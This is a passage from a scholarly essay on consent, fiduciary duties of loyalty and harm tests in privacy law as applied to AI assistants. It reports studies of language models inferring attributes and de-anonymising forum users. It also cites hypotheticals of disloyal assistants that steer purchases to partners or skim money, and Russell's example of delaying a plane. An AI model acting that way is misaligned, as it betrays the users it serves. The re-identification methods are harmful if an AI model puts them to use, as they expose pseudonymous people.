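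Solove's remedy is to keep consent but make it weaker. His "murky consent" would give an organisation only a limited licence to use the data, and regulators could later declare the consent invalid. The organisation would also have a duty to obtain consent properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid unreasonable risks. He argues that since this consent is a legal fiction, the law should at least ensure that what people consent to is good. But somebody would then have to judge what is good for them, and consent was attractive mainly because it avoided that judgement. Solove can reply that a regulator would only need to rule out bad bargains, which takes much less theory than finding the best one.

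### What some people's consent reveals about others

Other objections to consent would remain even if everyone read and understood every notice. *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) argues that companies can get around consent without breaking any promise. Companies think of many uses for data only after collecting it, so no notice could have described those uses. People who consent also reveal information about people who do not.

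*Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, a shorter version of Barocas and Nissenbaum's argument, illustrates this with the American retailer Target. Some customers revealed that they were pregnant by using Target's baby shower registry. The company's analysts worked out what these women tended to buy and looked for the same pattern in other customers' purchases. A woman who had told nobody she was pregnant could therefore get a high pregnancy score because strangers had signed up for the registry. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this "the tyranny of the minority". Once the people who consent are close to a representative sample, anyone else's refusal protects very little.

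The GDPR provides a partial answer. When a retailer applies the pattern to a particular customer, it is profiling her, and it needs a legal ground for that as well as for the registry. If the law required her consent for the profiling, her refusal would count again. But the retailer would have to tell her what it was trying to guess, and she would have to trust it not to guess if she refused.

Barocas and Nissenbaum still see a role for consent and compare data processing with medical research. By the time a patient signs a consent form, an ethics board has decided that the risks of the study are reasonable. It matters less that she does not understand everything, because the board's review also protects her. In their view, privacy law has too often relied on consent alone.

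### Asking again, or letting software answer

One way to defend consent is to ask people more than once. Under "dynamic consent", which medical researchers developed for collections of tissue and health records, each participant has an online account that shows proposed new studies and lets her change her choices. The woman who gave tissue to cancer research could use it to turn down the cosmetics company. This works fairly well for unforeseen uses, at least where participants care about the project. But if every organisation that held her data did the same, she would get far more requests than she does now.

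Software could also answer consent requests on the person's behalf. Two early attempts, P3P and the "Do Not Track" browser setting, failed, and California's privacy rules now support a successor, Global Privacy Control. Solove is sceptical because, although refusing everything is easy to automate, most people want to agree to some things, and which ones depends on the circumstances.

The European Union has considered a similar change. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, originally contained a proposal that could have ended cookie banners. After intensive lobbying, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, moved to delete the proposal (Dachwitz, 2026, *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*). The position the Council adopted in October 2026 puts no duty on browsers (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). It would also confirm that companies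 may develop AI with personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Websites would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament will probably not settle its position until February 2027.

An assistant built on a language model could do better than a browser setting because it can read a 4,000-word notice in seconds and compare it with the preferences its user has described. But it cannot warn her about uses the company has not yet thought of, and it may not be working only for her if its supplier profits from her data. It is unclear whether an assistant's click would count under the GDPR as an indication of her wishes.

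### What language models can infer

A person who consents to sharing something needs to know roughly what she is sharing. Language models have made that much harder to know, because they can work out a great deal from ordinary text and photos.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of the problem. The researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles and had people label them with eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They then asked several language models to infer these attributes from the users' comments. OpenAI's GPT-4 was right 84.6 per cent of the time, according to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023). With three guesses per attribute, accuracy reached 95 per cent. Anonymising the text first did not prevent the models from inferring attributes. Human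 investigators could make such inferences too, but the models did it 240 times as fast and at about a hundredth of the cost.

Later systems are more automated. AutoProfiler (Du and colleagues, 2025) uses four language model agents to extract sensitive attributes from pseudonymous accounts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports its accuracy as between 85 and 92 per cent. The two accuracy figures come from different tests, so they do not show how much the technology improved.

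Photos can also reveal more than the person who took them intended. Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, tested general-purpose models on single images from Google Street View. Many had a median error of less than 300 kilometres without training for the task. That is often enough to identify a country but not a street. *GeoShield* (2025) reports another study in which OpenAI's o3 model could locate users to street level in 60 per cent of cases. *GEO-Detective* (2025) cites research in which models inferred home addresses from everyday photos, and notes that several turns of conversation often reveal more than a single question.

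Lermen and colleagues went beyond attributes and tested whether language models could identify people. They started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users, or 67 per cent, and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

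The researchers also tried the agent on people whose identities were really hidden. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with parts of the transcripts redacted to protect the scientists. The agent seems to have identified 9 of the 33 who had talked about their past research. It probably got another two wrong, although the researchers could only check its answers by hand. In an earlier study of the same transcripts, Li had identified 6 of 24 scientists.

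In larger experiments, Lermen and colleagues used models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to match accounts that belonged to the same person. For comparison, they adapted an older statistical method that had linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. The table gives the share of people each method matched correctly when it left out uncertain matches so that 99 per cent of the rest were right.

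| Task | Sample | Language models | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | 987 profiles, about 89,000 possible accounts | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match a Reddit user across different film forums | 9,781 users | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match a Reddit user's older and newer comments, at least a year apart | 5,000 users, 10,000 possible matches | About a third | Close to 0% |

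The figure for the film forums is low overall, but it was much higher for people who had discussed more films. If the models only had to be right 90 per cent of the time, they matched 3.1 per cent of people who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1 per cent of those who had discussed ten or more. A single film review reveals little, so someone who considers each one separately will underestimate the risk of posting them all.

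These results probably overstate the danger for someone careful. People who link their forum account to LinkedIn are not trying to hide, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two accounts deliberately kept apart. The models may also have seen some of the posts in training. However, the models did better when they reasoned more, which suggests that stronger models will identify more people.

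A woman who joined a film forum under a pseudonym agreed to publish her opinions, not her name. Her agreement does not legally cover identifying her, because consent under the GDPR applies only to particular purposes. If a model infers an illness from her reviews, she does not seem to have "manifestly made public" that illness, an exception that would remove Article 9's special protection. But she had practical control only when she agreed to publish. When she posted, identifying her would have taken a skilled investigator hours, so she had little reason to expect it. Asking her permission before making the inference would give her back the choice, but someone who wants to expose her has no reason to ask.

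### People nobody asks

Inference can also affect people who disclosed nothing. If someone acted on one of the 25 wrong answers in the Hacker News experiment, a person who had never used the forum could take the blame for a stranger's posts.

Many bystanders are in the data from the start. The woman with the mood diary may talk about her sister's drinking, or her phone may pick up a colleague at the next table. She can consent for herself but not for them. Under the household exemption she does not need their permission to keep her diary, but the company has duties of its own. Article 14 of the GDPR generally requires an organisation that gets someone's data from another source to tell that person within a month, but does not require it to ask permission. The duty to inform does not apply if telling the person would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, as it probably would for someone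 overheard in a café.

A law could instead require consent from everyone the data is about, but few people would want a rule that strict. The woman would need her sister's permission before asking an assistant how to help her, and a single informer could keep the secret police archive closed to the historians by refusing.

Asking a bystander for permission can also be more intrusive than leaving him alone. To ask the colleague, the company would first have to find out who he was, perhaps by comparing his voice with other recordings. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an organisation that doesn't need to know who someone is does not have to identify him just to comply with the regulation. The colleague is probably better off if the company never learns his name, even though it then cannot ask him.

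## The duty to serve the person's interests

People who tap "I agree" may have little idea what they have agreed to, and their phones can pick up the voices of others who were never asked. Patients and legal clients are only slightly better placed, since few of them can judge the work they are paying for. The law requires doctors and lawyers to put the patient's or client's interests first, rather than relying on that person to supervise the work. Several legal scholars want companies that hold personal data to owe a similar **duty of loyalty**, a legal duty to act in another person's interests and not to put one's own or a third party's first. More recent proposals would extend the duty to AI assistants, which would turn the beneficiary test into an enforceable obligation.

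### Trustees, doctors and lawyers

Lawyers call a person who owes this duty a fiduciary. According to Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, the relationship requires one party to have discretion over matters central to the welfare of another, who cannot adequately protect herself. For example, a patient cannot check whether she needs an operation, and a child cannot audit a trustee. Discretion alone is not enough, since employers have plenty of it over their staff without being their fiduciaries. The fiduciary must also have undertaken, explicitly or implicitly, to act in the other person's interest, and that person must reasonably rely on the undertaking.

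Fiduciaries usually owe several duties. The duty of care requires a trustee to make decisions competently and find out what she needs to know. Candour requires a doctor who recommends a drug trial to tell the patient about any financial stake the doctor has in it. Confidentiality limits what a lawyer may do with a client's secrets.

Loyalty is the strictest of these duties. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a buyer who is willing to pay $10,000 for 100 widgets and sends an agent to get them. The agent pays only $9,000, charges the buyer the full $10,000 and pockets the rest. The agent has broken the duty even though the buyer got the widgets at the expected price. Lange points out that a trustee who puts the trust's money into a business from which she personally profits is also in breach, even if the investment does well. The wrong is in deciding under a conflict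 of interest, because nobody can rely on judgement of that kind. Since a good outcome does not excuse disloyalty, loyalty is closest to the role reading of "for" a person.

Fiduciaries also differ in whether they must do what the person wants or what is good for her. A lawyer may advise against a settlement but must follow the client's decision. The trustee of a teenage orphan may refuse to buy him a sports car and pay for his education instead. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Richards and Hartzog (2022) call these the obedience and "best interests" forms of loyalty. They correspond roughly to the preference and effect readings, and anyone who proposes applying loyalty to data has to choose between them.

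### Information fiduciaries

Solove suggested fiduciary duties for companies that collect personal data in a 2004 book. Jack Balkin, another American legal scholar, developed the best-known version in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015). He defines an information fiduciary as a person or business that has taken on special duties about information because of its relationship with someone (quoted in Haupt, *Platforms as Trustees*, 2020). Balkin argued that online companies resemble doctors and lawyers in this respect, because people have to tell them a great deal to get the service and cannot see what happens to the information afterward.

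Balkin also had a constitutional reason for the comparison. The First Amendment's protection of free speech may limit laws on what American companies can do with information. But as TeachPrivacy explains, Balkin thought it leaves lawmakers more room to regulate fiduciaries. For example, a lawyer who sells a client's secrets cannot easily defend the sale as free speech.

The comparison fits some platform activities better than others. LPE Project's *When All You Have Is a Fiduciary* finds it a good fit for data collection, because doctors and lawyers also need information to do their jobs and may use it only for that purpose. The comparison has also had little direct legal effect. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* observed that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary, and valued Balkin's idea mainly as a model for legislation.

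The most influential criticism came from Lina Khan and David Pozen in 2019. Tuch (2021), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, sets out their argument and replies to it. Khan and Pozen start from Delaware law, because the big American platforms are incorporated there and their directors must act in the interests of shareholders. Addictive behaviour, inflammatory posts and weak privacy norms are good for Facebook's business. If Facebook owed loyalty to its users, it would have to reduce all three, and its directors would be failing its shareholders. Lawmakers could avoid the conflict by letting the duty to users give way whenever it threatened the company's value. But Khan and Pozen doubt that such a duty would do anything or deserve the name "fiduciary".

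Tuch replies that nobody would owe both duties, because Delaware law binds directors and Balkin's duty would bind the company. Directors would have to make the company meet its legal obligations, including the new one. Large asset managers such as BlackRock already work this way. They are fiduciaries for their customers, and their directors answer to shareholders. Richards and Hartzog add that many laws, such as the minimum wage, reduce profits without putting directors in an impossible position. These replies seem to settle the narrow legal question of whether the two duties conflict.

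Khan and Pozen also argue that Facebook's interests are too far from its users' for any fiduciary relationship to work unless the company changes how it does business. Tuch answers that a strong temptation to exploit people is usually the reason for imposing fiduciary duties. He concedes that very strict duties could cut off some of a company's income, but thinks this might be desirable. Both sides seem to agree that a duty strict enough to matter would threaten advertising based on personal data, but they disagree about whether lawmakers would pass one. Khan and Pozen fear that lawmakers would pass a weak version and then lose interest in breaking up the largest companies. Richards and Hartzog see no need to choose between imposing duties and breaking up companies, since even a loyal company might need breaking up and a small one can be disloyal.

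### Best interests, within limits

Richards and Hartzog's proposal is more specific than Balkin's. A company would owe people loyalty if it invited and received their trust, if what they exposed made them vulnerable, and if the company controlled their data and what they saw online. The law would then bar the company from processing data or designing its product in a way that conflicted with those people's best interests.

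They prefer a duty to serve people's best interests over a duty to obey them, because most people online cannot give informed instructions. Their example is a user who deletes an email. A company bound to obey her would erase it at once, while a company bound to serve her best interests might keep it briefly in case she had deleted it by mistake. Secretly keeping it for the company's own use would be disloyal under either duty.

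Critics could call this duty paternalistic, and Richards and Hartzog partly accept that objection. They acknowledge that some people may want advertisements based on surveillance, and that every duty of loyalty involves some paternalism. They would also stop people from waiving the duty, since otherwise companies would add a waiver to the terms that almost nobody reads. This could prevent a person who understood the bargain and wanted it from making it. Solove's worry about overriding people's bad decisions also applies here.

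The duty covers only what the person has exposed, which keeps the proposal manageable. A dating app would have to serve its users' interests in the relationships they seek through it and in the data it collects, but it would not have to make them brush their teeth. The company therefore doesn't need a complete theory of what makes a life go well, though it may still face hard questions within its own field. For example, some users may do better with a lasting partner, while others may simply enjoy browsing.

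### Laws that use the idea

The Data Governance Act of 2022 contains the closest thing to a duty of loyalty in European data law. It regulates data intermediaries, such as a service through which patients can offer their health records to researchers. Under Article 12(m), an intermediary that helps people exercise their data rights must act in their best interest, in particular by explaining what the recipients intend to do with the data, and advising people where appropriate, before they consent. An explanatory recital calls this a fiduciary duty. Article 12 also bars the intermediary from using the data for its own purposes, which removes the main conflict of interest. However, the duty covers few companies and does not bind the recipients of the data. The Digital Omnibus, as the European Commission proposed it in 2025, would move the rules on intermediaries into another law and make registration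 voluntary.

The United Kingdom's children's code covers far more companies, since it applies to online services that children are likely to use. The data protection regulator takes the code into account when enforcing the law. Its first standard makes the best interests of the child "a primary consideration" in designing a service. This standard is weaker than a duty of loyalty because other interests can still count, though according to the code, a company's commercial interests are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy.

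American legislators have introduced stronger bills than they have passed. The federal Data Care Act of 2018 would have barred online services from using data to benefit themselves to a user's detriment, but only where the use would cause foreseeable and material harm or be unexpected and highly offensive. The New York Privacy Act of 2019 went much further, requiring companies to act in consumers' best interests without regard to the companies' own interests. It expressly ranked this duty above any duty to shareholders, a solution Khan and Pozen had considered. Neither bill became law. Maryland enacted a children's code in 2024 that uses a best-interests standard, and an industry group has challenged it in court.

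Richards and Hartzog think the United States already has one working model in HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. A hospital may use a patient's data to treat her, to get paid and to run its operations, but most other uses need special consent. HIPAA covers only certain organisations, so a mood diary app that someone downloads for herself usually falls outside it.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 uses the term "data fiduciary" for roughly what the GDPR calls a controller, but it imposes no general duty on these organisations to put people's interests ahead of their own. They must keep data secure, give notice, report breaches and delete data they no longer need. They also may not process a child's data in ways likely to harm the child's well-being.

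### Loyal AI assistants

An assistant that shops, books and negotiates for someone resembles a human agent more closely than a social network does, so it has more ways to be disloyal. Riedl and Desai describe a user who asks for a product at under $500. The assistant finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the assistant has a deal with the seller. The purchase is within the user's budget, and she may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would break the duty of loyalty.

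In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) made an early and detailed proposal for keeping AI assistants loyal to their users. They would judge an assistant's loyalty by how far its design avoids conflicts of interest, reveals those that remain and puts the user first. They want designers to remove clear conflicts, such as recommendations that earn the developer money, and to make any others obvious to the user. They also want designers to show what the system is optimising, so that users or auditors can check it. They think an assistant could be more loyal than a human professional, because it presumably has no salary or pride of its own to protect.

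The later proposals differ most over how to handle paid recommendations. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, relies mainly on disclosure. If payday lenders fund a platform, its assistant should mention this when a user asks about small-business loans, and xAI's chatbot Grok might remind a user who asks about Elon Musk that Musk owns it. If a conflict threatened the user's well-being seriously enough, the assistant could decline to answer. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, doubt that disclosure solves the problem, because a user cannot see the options her assistant rejected and may have told it to act without asking her. They would therefore also bar developers and deployers from steering users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests. For example, a travel assistant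 could not book a more expensive hotel from an affiliated chain without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would let companies use what an assistant learns for advertising or training new models, or sell it to others, if the user gives informed consent. That consent would again depend on notices that users don't read. Richards and Hartzog would not let users waive the duty, and anyone convinced by Solove's evidence about consent has reason to prefer their version, at least for advertising.

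Aguirre and colleagues propose changing the business model instead. Conflicts arise when a company's revenue depends on how its assistant behaves, so they would have customers pay for the assistant itself, through a subscription or the price of a phone. They admit that loyal assistants might then be available mainly to people who can afford them. Subscriptions also leave a conflict, because a company that needs renewals has a reason to make its customers dependent on the product.

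Lange concentrates on conflicts between a company's interests and those of its users. Companies train assistants partly on human ratings, which tends to make the assistants flatter people. A company that profits when users return has a further reason to train its assistant to agree with them. For Lange, a loyal developer should optimise measures of whether the assistant actually benefits users. Measures of satisfaction are imperfect but not necessarily disloyal. A measure tied to retention or revenue creates a conflict of interest when it influences how the assistant treats people, and the developer is then in breach of its duty even if no user has been harmed yet.

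The developer must eliminate such a conflict if it can. Otherwise it must neutralise the conflict, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour, and by letting outsiders review the training. If neither works, it must stop the conflicted activity. Lange doubts that current methods can fully separate engagement from what a commercial assistant learns, so this rule could be very demanding. Erickson asks for less, and would let companies pursue engagement if they ranked it below users' interests.

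These writers also disagree about whose view of the user's interests should count. In *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents*, the technologist Dazza Greenwood gives the example of Bob, who asks his assistant to find the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. Greenwood's loyal assistant puts Bob's stated interests first, which is close to obedience. Erickson's assistant would refuse to give advice on self-harm but would answer a question about vaping, perhaps with a warning. In one of Lange's cases, a developer decides that users would be better off with an assistant that pushes back more. It announces and explains the change, and accepts that engagement will fall. Lange still thinks the developer acts wrongly if it imposes the change on people who had set up the old assistant to suit themselves, because they never authorised the developer to decide what was good for them.

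Even the assistant's ethical training can conflict with loyalty. Riedl and Desai imagine an assistant choosing between two sellers of the same record player, one of whom campaigns against animal cruelty. The assistant pays more to buy from that seller because the assistant's developer trained it to care about animals. By the standards of agency law, it has put someone else's values ahead of the buyer's. The example is a little artificial, since an assistant could simply mention the campaign and let the buyer choose. But it shows how narrow loyalty is, because animals are not party to the transaction and an agent may not spend the buyer's money on them without permission.

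### When the data is about someone else

Suppose a man gives his AI assistant three years of messages from a former partner and asks where she probably lives now, whether she is seeing anyone and when she is most likely to feel lonely. The assistant earns no commission and shows no advertisements. It answers carefully and candidly, admits what it does not know and keeps the conversation confidential. This loyalty to him makes things worse for her, because he learns everything the assistant can infer and she never finds out.

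She is the data subject but not the user. In the mood diary example, the same woman is both, so an assistant that serves its user also serves the person whose data it reads. Most writers on information fiduciaries have this kind of case in mind. When the two are different people, a duty of loyalty to the user does not by itself protect the data subject, and it can make the assistant more effective when the user acts against her.

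Some limits would remain. Human agents may not break the law for their principals, and Riedl and Desai would hold AI to the same rule. Stalking is a crime in many countries, but working out someone's address from old messages may not be, at least until the man does something with it. A best-interests assistant might also refuse because the obsession is bad for him, but this would protect her only by luck, since the reason would disappear if he were calm and the information were useful to him in a dispute over money.

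The proposals for AI assistants mention other people mostly in passing. Erickson suggests that an assistant deciding what to refuse should consider whether the effects fall on the user alone or on others as well. Lange lets developers change a system to protect third parties, but the four duties in the proposal are owed only to users. Lange also leaves open what happens when people do not choose to deal with an AI system, as in employment. The framework therefore does not cover the call handler, both because her employer is the user and because she cannot easily avoid the software.

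Riedl and Desai give third parties more attention than most writers do, because third parties matter in agency law. Someone who deals with an agent needs to know whom the agent represents, and can sue an agent who exceeds its authority and causes a loss. A restaurant could insist on knowing whether a booking comes from a real customer or from a bot that resells tables. If the man's assistant contacted his former partner, the same principle would require it to say whom it was acting for. But these protections cover people the assistant deals with, so they do not help someone whose messages it only reads.

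Aguirre and colleagues come closer when they suggest that more advanced assistants could let users decide how much weight to give other people's interests, subject to a required minimum. They take the idea from an objection by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He imagines a user who has double-booked dinner with his wife and with the secretary-general, and an assistant that solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues also want assistants to keep track of where data came from and respect the originator's legal and privacy rights. This could count in the former partner's favour, since she wrote the messages, although they do not discuss such a case. They admit that none of this would stop bad actors, whose use of AI they regard as inevitable when people have powerful tools and a good deal of freedom.

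Others have proposed extending the duty itself beyond a company's own users. Solove's 2004 proposal covered data brokers, which often have no relationship with the people in their files. In 2020 Balkin wrote that digital companies should be fiduciaries towards their end users and anyone else whose data they collect in the course of business. The New York bill similarly extended the duty to "consumers", whether or not they were the company's customers. Richards and Hartzog are less consistent. They include large data brokers among the companies that should owe the fullest duty, but later concede that a duty based on relationships would leave brokers free to exploit people's data.

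Their partial solution is to make the duty follow the data. A company that shared a user's information would have to bind the recipient by contract to the same restrictions, and each recipient would have to do the same with the next. This works for information that someone entrusted to a company. But the former partner entrusted her messages to a man she was living with, who had signed no contract.

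If the assistant's developer also owed full loyalty to the man's former partner, it would face a conflict familiar in fiduciary law. A fiduciary must avoid owing one person a duty that clashes with what it owes another, which is why one lawyer should not represent both sides in a bitter divorce. An assistant that had to put both people first could not help him in any way that went against her, and often could not do the reverse. Richards and Hartzog discuss ways to handle competing duties of loyalty, such as ranking them or treating the beneficiaries fairly and impartially. Impartiality may suit a company with millions of users whose interests differ slightly, but it is a poor fit for an assistant that someone has chosen to take his side.

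A weaker duty to non-users looks more workable. The assistant would act for its user, but its developer would also have to prevent it from being used against the people in the data. Part of Balkin's original account suggests such a duty, since he wrote that information fiduciaries must not "harm the interests of the people whose information they collect". The UK children's code has a small rule of this type for parental monitoring, where the parent gives the instructions and the child is the data subject. A service that offers monitoring must give the child an obvious sign when it is on, so the parent can still watch, but not in secret.

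Even a weaker duty cannot forbid every use that goes against a data subject's interests. Suppose the former partner has the assistant and asks it to list the threats in the man's messages so that she can apply for a court order. The assistant would again be reading an ex-partner's private messages and using them against the person who wrote them. Most people would want it to help her but not him. Neither loyalty to the user nor a ban on working against the data subject gives both answers. Telling the cases apart requires asking how much damage each use would do and whether anything justifies it.

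### Do people care who benefits?

Survey experiments offer some evidence about whether ordinary people judge data uses in this way. In a factorial vignette study, researchers write a short scenario and randomly vary its details, such as the type of data, the recipient and the purpose. Each participant rates several versions. Because the details vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each detail affects the ratings.

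Kirsten Martin and Helen Nissenbaum used this method in 2016 to re-examine older privacy surveys, which had asked about "sensitive" information without saying who would receive it or why. They found that people's judgements depended on the recipient and the use as well as the type of information, even among people whom the older surveys would have classed as unconcerned about privacy. In a similar study in 2021, Sarah Gilbert, Jessica Vitak and Katie Shilton asked American Facebook users about research that uses social media posts. Participants' comfort depended on the researchers' field, the content of the posts, the purpose of the study and whether people knew about the data collection.

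These results fit the beneficiary test but do not isolate it, because changing the purpose from public health to marketing also changes how familiar the use is and how much people trust whoever is behind it. A 2021 German study by Frederic Gerdon, Nissenbaum and others comes closer to isolating it, because it varied whether the data served a private or a public benefit. When the researchers repeated the study during the COVID-19 pandemic, people had become more willing to let a public agency use health data to fight disease. This suggests people will accept some uses that mainly help others when the need is clear.

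None of these studies tests the hardest case for loyalty. A direct test would keep the messages, the assistant and the inference the same and vary only who is asking: the person who wrote the messages, someone who wants to help her, or someone who wants to use them against her.

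## Harm: balancing tests and banned practices

A woman might ask an assistant to list the threats in her former partner's messages, and he might ask it to work out from her messages where she lives. Both requests involve extracting information from another person's messages, but the harm test quickly separates them, because his could lead him to her home, while hers might lead to a court order that his own threats would justify. The test can be applied even when nobody has asked the data subject for permission, but it requires an estimate of the damage and a view about what excuses it. The estimates are often poor, and people disagree about the excuses.

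### Regulating by harm instead of by type of data

Many privacy laws give extra protection to certain types of data, as Article 9 of the GDPR does for health and religion. In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) argues that this is a basic mistake, because nobody can tell how dangerous data is just by looking at it. He wants protection to be proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using and transferring the data. For example, Article 9 gives extra protection to the former partner's religion, which the man has probably known for years, but not to her home address, which may be the most dangerous thing he could learn about her.

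Inference makes the categories harder to defend. The consultation version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024) on legitimate interests cites EU court rulings under which data is sensitive if someone could objectively infer sensitive information from it, even if the inference is wrong or the organisation did not mean to make it. Language models can infer so much from ordinary text that this rule, read literally, would cover almost any long chat history, and the category would no longer identify the data that needs more protection.

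Categories do have a practical advantage. A clinic knows whether it holds medical records, but predicting how those records will affect people is much harder, especially once other organisations have copies.

A law based on harm also needs to define what counts as harm. *Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022) sorts privacy harms into seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship. Call scoring could cause several at once. The call handler may lose pay and sleep badly, and the software may mark her down for her accent. Autonomy harms, the broadest type, include manipulation, loss of control over one's data, and the "chilling effect" that makes people avoid lawful activities because someone may be watching.

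American courts have often refused to recognise such harms. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The bureau had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Supreme Court let those people sue for damages. It held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm, because the false alerts had stayed in the bureau's own files. The bureau had been equally careless with both groups, which differed mainly in whether a business had happened to ask for a report.

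European law is more generous, but it also requires people to show damage before they can receive compensation. Austria's postal service used an algorithm to guess people's political sympathies from social and demographic data. One man, who had not consented, was upset to learn which party the algorithm had linked him to and asked for €1,000. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. He had to show that he had suffered damage, though it did not have to be serious.

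Citron and Solove reply that whether a court should require proof of harm depends on the lawsuit's purpose. The court needs to know what the plaintiff lost if the lawsuit is meant to compensate her, but her loss may be irrelevant if it is meant to deter companies from breaking the law. A Jotwell review of their article describes the underlying tension as American law's reliance on individual lawsuits to deal with violations that do most of their damage in aggregate. Many small intrusions may together change how people behave, even if no one person can prove much harm.

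The typology may also be incomplete. *Privacy Harms* draws on American case law, and *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) cites empirical research in which people experience privacy harms very differently from how legal frameworks describe them. Some wrongs may involve no damage. If a stranger reads a woman's diary, puts it back and forgets it, many people would say he has wronged her, even if a court could not measure any damage.

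### The legitimate-interests test

The most widely used harm test in European data law is probably Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, which allows an organisation to process personal data without consent for its own "legitimate interests" or someone else's. Under the EDPB's final version of the guidelines (2026), adopted on 10 November, there must be a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the data subject's interests and rights must not override it. The organisation makes this assessment itself before processing begins and should keep a record of it.

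An interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly stated and real at the time. The consultation version gives examples of interests that fail this test. A company that wants to email customers about electronic cigarettes has no legitimate interest in doing so, because EU law generally prohibits such advertising. A neighbourhood group that wants cameras "for the greater good of society" has stated its interest too vaguely. A newspaper that keeps a list of former subscribers in case it ever launches a magazine has only a hypothetical interest. Making money can be a legitimate interest, and so can checking whether people are likely to repay a loan.

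Processing is necessary only if the organisation could not reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively in a less intrusive way. The balancing then depends on what the data is, who holds it, what could happen to the person and what she could reasonably expect. The possible consequences include financial loss, discrimination, damage to her reputation or negotiating power, and the feeling that someone is always watching her.

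Suppose the call handler's employer scores transcripts of her calls to find staff who are rude to customers. The aim is lawful and real, but the scoring would not be necessary if supervisors could find these staff "just as effectively" by listening to a sample of calls, or only to those that led to complaints. The employer will answer that a sample misses most calls. That wording makes the employer's case easier, because few methods can match software that reads every transcript.

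The balancing test is harder for the employer to pass. Its power over its staff counts against it, as do the scale of the monitoring and any effect on pay. It cannot rely on having told staff about the monitoring, because under the EDPB's consultation version a notice alone does not mean that people can reasonably expect the processing. Similar monitoring at other call centres does not help it much either. An employer would probably fail the test if it scored every call and cut pay accordingly, but it might pass if it checked only the calls customers complained about, even though some call handlers would be worse off. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a call handler could still object, and the employer would then have to stop unless it had compelling grounds to continue.

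The test therefore permits some uses that go against the data subject's interests. The EDPB wrote in 2024 that the balancing is meant to avoid disproportionate impacts on people, not every impact. In one of its examples, a taxi passenger opens a door and damages a passing scooter. The scooter's owner asks the taxi company for the passenger's name so that he can sue. Disclosing the name is bad for the passenger, and a company that owed its passengers full loyalty could hardly volunteer it. Yet Article 6(1)(f) may allow the disclosure, because the owner has a legitimate interest in compensation.

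The final guidelines seem somewhat more favourable to business than the draft. Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, finds that they recognise commercial interests more clearly and accept that some legitimate interests weigh more than others. They also count the benefits of processing in the balance, along with safeguards that the GDPR already requires, whereas the draft counted only safeguards beyond the legal minimum as mitigating measures. A benefit to the data subject can now help justify a use, so the balancing test includes part of the beneficiary test, but a use can still pass without benefiting her. Wery thinks it remains unclear how far a regulator may substitute its own judgement for a company's. This uncertainty matters a great deal when the company doing the weighing also profits from the result.

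The EDPB (2024) applied the same three steps to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* reports two of its examples, a conversational agent that assists users and AI that improves cybersecurity. Both can benefit individuals, and both can rest on legitimate interests if the processing is strictly necessary and the balancing test favours it. In July 2026 the EDPB published a draft on collecting training data from the web, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which notes that people are often unaware of this collection. The right to object does little for people who do not know their data is being collected, so the draft relies heavily on measures companies can take without waiting for objections, such as excluding certain types of data and skipping websites that clearly oppose scraping.

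The Digital Omnibus could change this test but had not done so by early December 2026. EU governments were divided for months. In their April draft, they rejected a new article on AI and legitimate interests, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In October they accepted it as Article 88bis, covering both the development and operation of AI. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position.

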